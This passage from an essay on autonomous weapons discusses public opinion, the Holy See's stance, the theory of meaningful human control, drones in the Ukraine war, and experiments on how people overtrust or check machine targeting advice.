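| 2015 | Which weapons their own military should use | 71% preferred remote-controlled ones |
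| 2015 | Which weapons they would rather face in an attack | 60% preferred remote-controlled ones |
| 2017 | Autonomous weapons | 56% against, 24% in favour |

Opposition was greater than support in every survey, but its size depended on the question. In 2015, 67% of people supported banning every type, while 85% objected to offensive use. Fewer people preferred remote control when imagining themselves as the target than when imagining their own side attacking. These were separate questions, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. Measuring that effect would require giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, for example with and without the phrase "killer robots". In the Ipsos results, opposition varied from 69% in Russia to 45% in the United States and 31% in India. All of these surveys are at least nine years old, and the wars fought since then may have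 changed people's minds.

It is also unclear what the respondents were objecting to. Those in the 2011 survey gave three main reasons: people should remain responsible, the technology might endanger civilians, and humans should always make life-or-death decisions. Better technology could address the worry about civilians. Another 2017 survey, of the American public and staff of the Dutch defence ministry, came closer to testing the dignity argument because it compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. A lack of respect for human dignity was still one of the main objections, so the intuition isn't just a fear of malfunction. The military and the public were about equally concerned.

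A widely held intuition can still be wrong. As Amanda Sharkey notes, people have not always seen slavery as an affront to dignity. The ICRC itself says that public opinion is not the same as public conscience and that nobody should reduce ethics to opinion polls.

Opinion may have a more limited role, because what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. In a society that covers its dead, leaving a body uncovered is an insult, whatever the intent. If most people regard death by machine as degrading, an army that uses such weapons knowingly expresses contempt. Sparrow concedes that the theoretical case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still thinks it strong enough to demand a prohibition. The appeal to convention seems to me too weak to justify a ban on its own. A medic who had to choose between covering a body and treating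 a wounded man should treat the man, and an army that had to choose between respecting a convention and preventing civilian deaths should likewise prevent the deaths.

### The Holy See

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, takes part in the UN talks and has long opposed letting machines decide to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes Pope Francis as saying in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups had called for urgent action in a joint statement the year before.

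In a speech at La Sapienza University in Rome in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV asked for closer monitoring of AI so that it "does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices" (The Next Web, *Pope Leo XIV calls AI-directed warfare a "spiral of annihilation"*). Later that month he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. Presenting it on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) said he had heard "very troubling voices" about increasingly autonomous weapons. In the encyclical, he writes that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and that nobody may delegate it to "opaque or automated processes".

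The word "opaque" makes this demand broader than a ban on autonomous weapons. An officer who approves a target because a program recommended it, without being able to find out why it did, has arguably delegated the decision to an opaque process, even though she gave the order. Leo also connects the issue to the Church's just war tradition. According to the ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), he warned that delegating decisions about force to machines undermines the basis for justifying war.

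His reasons concern the people who kill as well as the people they kill. The American Catholic bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* quotes his claim that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation, for it involves conscience". Heyns later argued, similarly, that delegation also violates the dignity of those in whose name the machine kills, because they lose the chance to make a moral decision. This argument avoids Zając's reply that Emil has no right to particular thoughts in his enemy's head, because the duty to think no longer depends on such a right. A person can accept it without sharing the Church's beliefs. But if human crews make more fatal mistakes than the machine would, the argument is difficult to defend to the families of civilians, who could fairly ask why their relatives had to die so that a soldier could exercise her conscience.

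## Meaningful human control as tracking and tracing

Almost nobody opposes human control over weapons, but its advocates have described it in different ways. Leo XIV asked for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible". Campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" thirteen years earlier, and two philosophers at Delft University of Technology later built a theory on that phrase. They hold that people control a weapon if it responds to the right human reasons and if someone understands it well enough to answer for what it does. The theory implies that a person who presses the button may lack control and that someone far away may have it.

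### A campaign phrase

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". The non-profit Article 36 replied in April that his ministry's doctrine was more ambiguous. In a 2011 doctrine note, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system applied the law of war properly.

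Even the most autonomous weapon has a mission set by a person, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. Article 36 instead asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set three minimum requirements. First, the people planning and launching an attack need information about the area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why the system has suggested a particular target. Second, an operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

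Article 36 accepted that a single attack may involve several objects, but it believed human control was no longer meaningful once a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely consideration. Others soon called for "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that this left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A general who decides which province a drone may patrol controls the weapon in some sense, but may know nothing about any of its attacks.

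The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular with diplomats, but engineers couldn't tell from it what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory.

### Roots in the philosophy of free will

Philosophers have long disagreed about what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions. Incompatibilists think that nobody can be responsible for an action that genes, upbringing and circumstances fully explain. Some conclude that humans must have a special power to escape such causes, and others conclude that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for an action that has a complete causal explanation, provided it came about in the right way.

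This dispute affects whether humans can be responsible for decisions that machines help make. If responsibility requires a power that only humans have, handing a machine any part of a decision might remove human responsibility for that part. If responsibility depends instead on how the decision came about, a machine can be part of the process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't take sides in the general debate, but they borrow a compatibilist account that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

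Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for moral responsibility. First, the process that leads to a person's action must respond to reasons across a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man may see an excellent reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to act on it, so he isn't fully responsible for staying indoors. Second, the process must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin owns the process, because she knows that it is random and that others will hold her to the result.

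Fischer and Ravizza applied their conditions to what happens inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply them to a larger process that includes the weapon, its displays, its operators and the procedures they follow. They call the first condition tracking and the second tracing.

### Tracking

A weapon satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a building unless there are children inside. The system has to detect any children who are there, hold fire because of them, and avoid reporting children when there are none.

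A good record isn't enough to show that a weapon meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and explain it with a tennis match. A viewer watches Roger Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. In fact, rain has interrupted play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's final, so the viewer's belief is true as well as reasonable. But she doesn't know he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

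Software can be right by luck in a similar way. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The Patriot software that labelled a Tornado as a missile had the same kind of fault, because it responded to features that a friendly aircraft can share with a missile.

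The relevant reasons can belong to a commander, a designer or a legislator, not only to the operator. Arkin's governor could count as under human control when it blocks an operator's attack near a cemetery, because it would be responding to the reasons of the people who wrote the rules. The condition is therefore hard to apply without first deciding whose reasons should prevail.

The human reasons that a weapon tracks can be bad. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because that suits her plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the attack is under meaningful human control, since the weapon does what she wants and she understands what she is doing. Her control is part of what makes her guilty of a crime.

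### Tracing

Tracing extends a familiar way of assigning blame. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. If somebody secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility traces back to that person.

For a weapon, the tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, the weapon's capabilities and possible effects, and also that people may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must understand both. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it confuses tractors with tanks but assume that any commander will allow for this. The commander knows that he is responsible for the drone's attacks, but he has had little training and thinks it is more accurate than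 it is. No one is then in a position to prevent the drone from killing a farmer on his tractor. A responsibility gap can open in this way even if the machine is quite simple.

Tracing depends mostly on what people do before anything goes wrong. Airliners have collision avoidance systems that steer them away from nearby aircraft in a split second, and pilots normally defer to them because there is no time to think. According to van den Hoven, the pilot has an earlier duty to check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. The pilot also relies on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility for a crash may trace back to them. Designers have a duty not to make the pilot's checks unreasonably difficult.

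### Why a person at the button is neither enough nor necessary

Dana, the air defence operator with twelve seconds to decide, pressed the button herself but lacked meaningful control, because her system could not respond to the fact that the object was an air ambulance. Adding a second operator with the same screen would not have fixed this.

Whether a person must be directly involved at the time of an attack is more contentious. Asaro, whose demanding standard for human control DiNapoli cites, thinks a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures when deciding to deploy an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that the existing procedures are sufficient, because commanders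 may not be able to follow them well enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could obey the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needed, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators had been trained. Ordering her to consider all this doesn't give her the knowledge to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also side with the critics about the robots of 2018. They thought such a robot would not be under meaningful human control if it decided to attack without supervision in an unstructured environment.

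### Turning the conditions into a design

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, most of them engineers and designers at Delft, turned the two conditions into four properties that a system should have. Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to weapons.

1. People have defined the situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral limit, because a hammer can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. A drone might be able to recognise vehicles in a town, and its owners might still forbid it to attack there.
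2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. It is dangerous if a driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as being in charge.
3. People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver who gets a warning at the last second has the authority to steer but not the ability to avoid a crash.
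4. The machine's actions have clear links to human decisions. People who make morally important choices know at the time that they are doing so, and investigators can later find the choices that led to any particular result.

These properties lead to fairly concrete demands on a weapon. The third column of the table uses failures and examples discussed earlier.

| Design demand | Why it matters for control | What can happen without it |
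|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | The weapon doesn't meet situations that its sensors can't interpret | A drone that confuses tractors with tanks searches farmland at harvest time |
| Predictable behaviour | The user's reasons for launching the weapon are also reasons for what it does next | An update changes the software after the tests |
| Readable displays | Facts that would change the operator's mind reach her in time | The Vincennes's large screens don't show that the airliner is climbing |
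| Training that covers the machine's mistakes | Someone understands what the weapon can't do | A Patriot crew has had little practice with false alarms |
| A way to stop the attack | Reasons that arise after launch can still make a difference | A soldier surrenders, and nobody can call the weapon back |
| Records of decisions | Investigators can trace an attack to the people behind it | Nobody can establish who set the search area |

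Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that engineers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be acceptable in a lane without them. Similarly, a crude weapon in an empty stretch of sea may be under better control than a sophisticated one in a town.

Some of these demands are hard to meet together in war. A remote stop command needs a working radio link, and the enemy has good reason to jam it.

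### Finishing an attack after the link fails

Russian jamming often cuts Ukrainian drone operators' signal shortly before impact, so many of their drones have a "target lock". HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes how it works, based on the account of Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator finds and selects a target on the video feed, then marks it for the drone's software, which keeps the drone on course for that object even if the video and command links fail. A Norwegian report, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), likewise found in June that people were still flying the drones, with software steering the last part of the attack.

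These drones are not autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, because a person has already picked the target. Suppose an operator, Iryna, identifies a military supply truck, locks on to it and loses the link six seconds before impact. The drone still tracks her main reason for attacking, which is that this is an enemy truck. It can't respond to any new reason to stop, such as the driver climbing out with his hands up, but neither can an artillery shell, and six seconds leaves little time for the situation to change. Tracing is also straightforward if Iryna knows how the lock works and that the link often fails, because she accepted that risk when she locked on.

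Her control depends on design choices she may not see. If the truck drives under trees, the drone could crash into open ground or select the nearest similar vehicle. If it selects another vehicle, it has a new target, and Iryna's decision no longer covers the attack. Designers could prevent this by making the drone abandon the attack if it loses the object she marked. They could also limit how far from the target she can lock on, since a five-minute lock leaves much more time than a shorter one for a civilian bus to pull up beside the truck.

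According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Ukraine wants such software both to counter jamming and to reduce the number of decisions each operator has to make, so that one person might direct many drones at once. That could weaken control even if a person still picked every target. If Iryna had to choose targets for ten drones, she would have a tenth of the time to check each truck.

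### Letting the drone choose

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, Ukrainian officials and experts believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it then chose its final target by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that its software was trained to recognise propane tanks, but that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up before reaching them.

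The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side and is good but incomplete. The drones had cameras and small computers but no antennas to communicate with an operator. A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a programmed route, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita explains in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Experts found stronger evidence on an unencrypted computer, from which they recovered images of the terrain and code showing what the drone could recognise. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, considers this the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians, if the findings hold up.

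The person who sent the drone chose this petrol station as the target, and the software was meant to choose which object to hit there. If the sender wanted to destroy a civilian petrol station, the drone was tracking his reasons fairly well until it hit the building. But if the relevant reasons are those of the law of war, the drone was not tracking them, because none of these reports describes anything that would have made it turn away from customers at the pumps. A pilot with a video link could have looked for people near the tanks and broken off the attack.

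But I don't think the strike shows a responsibility gap. Someone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city, with no way to call them back, can foresee that people may die. The software's choice between one tank and another hardly affects that person's responsibility. Whoever launched this drone may have done so with all the understanding that tracing requires.

A drone that searches a large area on a lawful mission is harder to judge. Suppose Iryna's army sends one along 30 kilometres of road to look for supply trucks. She doesn't know which trucks it will find, or what will be next to them. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a long independent flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or its own side. The tracking condition would require a road that civilians don't use, a type of truck that few civilians drive, and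 a search short enough for both facts to remain true. The tracing condition would require someone who knew the drone's error rate, set those limits and understood that she would have to answer for its mistakes.

Weapons like this still seem to be at an early stage. Meduza reported in August that both armies were experimenting with AI, but that they had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets an operator had chosen. Ukraine was testing target-selecting software in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, but these tests were attacks on a city, so it isn't clear where testing ends and regular use begins. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, had already reported mass use there three days before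 the petrol station strike.

### Can anyone measure it?

Tracking is difficult to measure because it concerns what a weapon would do in situations that may never have occurred. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that its drone will attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 soldiers who are trying to surrender. It would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, since a drone with exactly that error rate would pass 3,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time. It would need more tests for night, smoke and snow, and would have to repeat them whenever the software changed. A simulator could run that many tests, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated soldiers resemble real ones.

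Tracing is difficult to measure because it depends on what people understand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a chapter that applies meaningful human control to AI in general, suggests that accountability becomes clearer if people can prove they met reasonable control obligations at the critical stage. That seems right, but an army can collect signatures, as Arkin's responsibility advisor would, much more easily than it can check understanding. A better test would be to give commanders unfamiliar missions and ask where the weapon was likely to fail.

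Even good measurements would not show how much control is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that all four properties come in degrees, and that deciding how much of each is sufficient requires careful study of the particular case. At a minimum, they say, a system must have some of each property to be under meaningful human control. Above that minimum, two governments could accept the theory and reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. The law of war also relies on vague words, such as "excessive", and people still find it useful. But an army that applies a vague standard to its own weapons, using secret test results, will probably conclude that they meet it.

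The theory could also permit much more autonomy than the people who coined the phrase wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that highly autonomous future weapons could remain under meaningful human control if technology and institutions improve and the weapons' use is properly limited. They require only one person with the right understanding, who could be a designer who has never seen the battlefield. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are stricter, since they want everyone who makes a morally important decision about the system to understand its significance. Neither version requires a person to consider each target, so Article 36 could fairly object that the words "over individual attacks" have been left out again.

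Defenders of the theory can reply that a rule requiring someone to approve each attack would permit Dana's approval, given in twelve seconds on the basis of a coloured label, but prohibit a well-tested weapon that targets only warships in an otherwise empty sea. This is a strong argument against relying on human approval alone. It doesn't address the objection that it is wrong for a machine to select a person to kill, however well it performs. People who hold that view could use the tracking condition to support it. If the relevant reasons include those a person might have for sparing an enemy, the drone that killed Emil on his riverbank did not satisfy the condition.

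## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice to kill

A rule that a person must approve each attack protects people on the ground only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a false label, and the officers of the Vincennes overlooked accurate data. But a few disasters can't show how often human checks fail, because nobody investigates the errors that an operator catches. Experimenters can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss. Some participants usually gave way to worthless advice about killing, while others hardly reacted to good advice.

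### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to choose targets for a simulated drone with help from a robot whose advice was random. They ran the experiment first with 135 students and then with 423 American adults online.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol. They decided which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion and answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They had also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian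 deaths, so participants couldn't protect civilians simply by never firing.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

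After the robot disagreed, the online adults were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. They were somewhat more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which is mildly reassuring.

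Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. It was overtrust in that the advice was worthless, but the participants couldn't discover this, because they couldn't look at the photographs again and nobody told them which answers had been right. Those who changed their minds had rated their confidence at only about 50 out of 100, and the online adults thought the robot was better at the task than they were. A person who is guessing and believes her partner is competent has good reason to defer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who cannot check a machine than about people who can but don't bother. Holbrook and colleagues also acknowledge that it is far from real targeting, and none of the participants took part as trained military staff.

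### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, in which some of each aircraft's features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at it.

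After giving an answer, the participant usually received a suggestion and could change the answer. The suggestion came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. A short description presented the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested, and the suggestion was right or wrong at random. These three variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant got no suggestion.

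People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When an algorithm advised them, the predicted switching rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident about what it can do, then learn its limits as they learn more. This pattern is plausible, but the differences are small and few participants had a strong background in AI. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

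The 23% is much lower than Holbrook's figures at least partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it would have disagreed about half the time. If nearly all the switching happened when the adviser disagreed, participants switched in about 46% of those rounds. Switching could also be a good use of the advice, when it changed a wrong answer to a right one. Many participants had reason to want help, as they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing.

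### Cadets who could see for themselves

A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task in 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the aircraft against a guide. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

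Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but accept that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, with 77% correct during practice against the civilians' 52%, although the comparison adjusts for this. The finding that both groups rejected good advice about 45% of the time is probably misleading. The number of rounds used to calculate it equals the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to count people as rejecting advice when they kept a correct answer that the algorithm agreed with.

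Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave 81 Australian trainee officers a more realistic task. Each trainee controlled a remote gun protecting a patrol and watched 12 short films in which a stranger approached carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software produces, either right or wrong, and others had none.

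The labels made no statistically significant difference, though with only 81 participants the study could have missed a modest effect. The trainees made enough mistakes for good advice to help. In one set of films, they were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, which meant shooting someone who posed no threat. Correct labels didn't detectably reduce these mistakes.

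Dobos and colleagues warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and they think this may have led some trainees to ignore the labels. But Holbrook's robot also introduced itself as fallible, and people followed its advice anyway. A more likely explanation is that the trainees could look at the stranger, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol.

### Distrust is not the same as checking

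Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, drew attention to a much larger military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. One of the researchers, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no automation bias, and he criticises lawyers and ethicists for assuming that it is inevitable.

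This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to computers. But comparing approval rates for two sources doesn't show how many wrong proposals people caught. A reviewer who accepted every proposal from human analysts and nine in ten from the software would seem averse to algorithms, but might not have checked any of them. Participants in a study also know that researchers are watching. A reader of Schneier's post contrasted the result with reports of very quick approvals in Gaza. Another noted from the paper's tables that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, so human reviewers may add their own bias.

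The military participants in the West Point and Australian experiments were cadets, not serving officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but asked what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. An officer who expresses sensible views about trust can still miss a bad recommendation in the middle of the night.

The adviser may influence what the reviewer thinks is right as well as what she thinks is true. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. They then chose among five options in an imaginary war in which saving civilians meant sacrificing soldiers. Protecting every civilian would result in 6 million deaths in total, and protecting every soldier would result in 4 million.

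The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their choice. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, though only about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. There was no correct answer, so the study can't measure undue trust, and some cadets may have found the second argument better. But an army that designed software to give only one side of such an argument could influence its officers' choices without telling them anything false.

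### What helps a person catch an error

In the Israeli experiments, the gap in how participants responded to human and machine advice disappeared when they got more detail about the basis for a recommendation. *Black Box Warfare* credits these explanations with reducing aversion to machine advice and encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. An earlier study by the National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable, although people who considered themselves experts engaged with the software only reluctantly.

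Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises tests on civilian tasks, reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced undue trust only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that a targeting screen should show the photograph, its date and any conflicting report beside the recommendation. A paragraph about how the software weighed 40 variables might reassure the reviewer without helping her find a mistake.

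Descriptions of a system's reliability carry a similar risk. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing. In the experiment, the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one, although relying more on a tested system would be sensible elsewhere. A reliability statement or a confidence score is useful only if someone has checked that it matches the system's performance in the conditions where the reviewer is working.

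Another group of remedies, called cognitive forcing, interrupts people before they can accept advice. The software may withhold its recommendation until they have made their own judgement, or make them consider why the recommendation could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, a task closer to targeting than most because it also involves predicting whether a stranger is dangerous. Holbrook's participants recorded their own judgement before hearing the robot's, and most still deferred to it. Making people decide first probably helps only if they have evidence they can recheck when the machine's advice differs from their judgement.

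According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the forcing designs that most reduce undue trust are often the ones users find frustrating and cumbersome, and too much interruption can make their work worse. A compulsory delay that gives a reviewer nothing new to look at seems especially likely to slow her down without making her more accurate.

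In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people an AI model's two best answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. The researchers call this overreliance, though people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they did without help.

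The most encouraging example comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which people used an AI assistant to check court cases against a list of requirements. They caught most of the wrong recommendations and gained more from good advice than they lost from bad. So human review can work, at least where a person can compare each recommendation with a definite requirement. It is often harder to judge whether a man on a screen is a fighter, and there may be no document that would settle the question.

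All of these experiments used machines too unreliable for any army to knowingly buy, which limits how well their results apply to war. Holbrook's robot disagreed at random, and the aircraft advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 400 good proposals in a row may be less alert than a participant who has done 12 rounds in a laboratory.

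### A thousand proposed targets

In this invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are mistakes. A careful reviewer rejects 50% of the mistakes and 10% of the lawful targets. A hurried reviewer rejects 10% of the mistakes and 1% of the lawful targets. A third reviewer dislikes the software and rejects 20% of all proposals, without being able to tell which are wrong.

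| Reviewer | Mistakes rejected | Good proposals rejected | Total approved | Mistakes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Careful | 50 | 90 | 860 | 50 (5.8%) |
| Hurried | 10 | 9 | 981 | 90 (9.2%) |
| Distrustful | 20 | 180 | 800 | 80 (10%) |

The hurried reviewer is barely better than no reviewer. The distrustful one prevents 20 wrongful strikes, but only because she blocks strikes in general, and each target she approves is as likely to be a mistake as it would be without her review. So evidence that soldiers are wary of AI doesn't show that their approval is an effective check.

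The careful reviewer stops 40 more mistakes than the hurried one, but she also rejects 81 more lawful targets, some of whom may go on to kill her comrades. Still, staff can often reconsider a target they rejected, whereas they can't undo a strike.

If a second reviewer caught half of the mistakes that the careful reviewer missed, the number of mistakes approved would fall from 50 to 25. But if both reviewers relied on the same outdated photograph, the second might also miss all 50.

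Commanders sometimes treat an approval as transferring responsibility to the person who gave it. Suppose the careful reviewer would also have caught the 10 mistakes that the hurried one caught. Then 50 of the 90 mistakes that the hurried reviewer approved would have got past the careful reviewer with the same screen. Signing doesn't make the hurried reviewer any more to blame for those 50, unless she had some other reason to know she shouldn't sign. The people who built the system, supplied its data or accepted its error rate bear much more responsibility.

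Blame for the other 40 depends on why she hurried. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 proposals takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. At one minute each, it takes just over two shifts. A commander who assigns two shifts has in effect chosen a hurried review, even if his written orders require diligence. If he assigned 42 and she spent the time on her phone, the blame is mostly hers, though the log would record the same approval in either case.

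### The duty to make a decision possible

Professionals answer for what they sign, and an officer who accepts the job of reviewer arguably accepts this too. But an auditor who can't see a company's books may refuse to approve its accounts. An officer who can't check a proposed strike likewise needs the power to send it back as unchecked, without having to prove that it is wrong. If she has that power and approves the strike anyway, she shares the blame. But if her superiors treat every returned proposal as a failure to keep up, they have demanded her signature without letting her make the judgement it is supposed to represent.

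A duty to decide therefore creates duties for other people. Designers owe the reviewer evidence she can check in the time she has, including evidence against the recommendation. Commanders owe her training, enough time and a manageable number of proposals. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and how institutions evaluate their staff determine whether people exercise judgement or treat it as an obstacle. Better software can't compensate for a commander who rewards officers only for the number of targets they process.

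Armies could test whether they are meeting these duties by planting wrong proposals among good ones during exercises and counting how many of each the reviewers reject. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that units appoint an officer for responsible AI, who would document system flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority. That officer would need enough independence to report that the commander had set the pace too high.

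The number of proposals matters even if the review works. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and software that finds 50 in a day. Carefully reviewing those 50 at 20 minutes each would take almost 17 hours a day. A commander who can't provide that much review time should have the software propose fewer targets.

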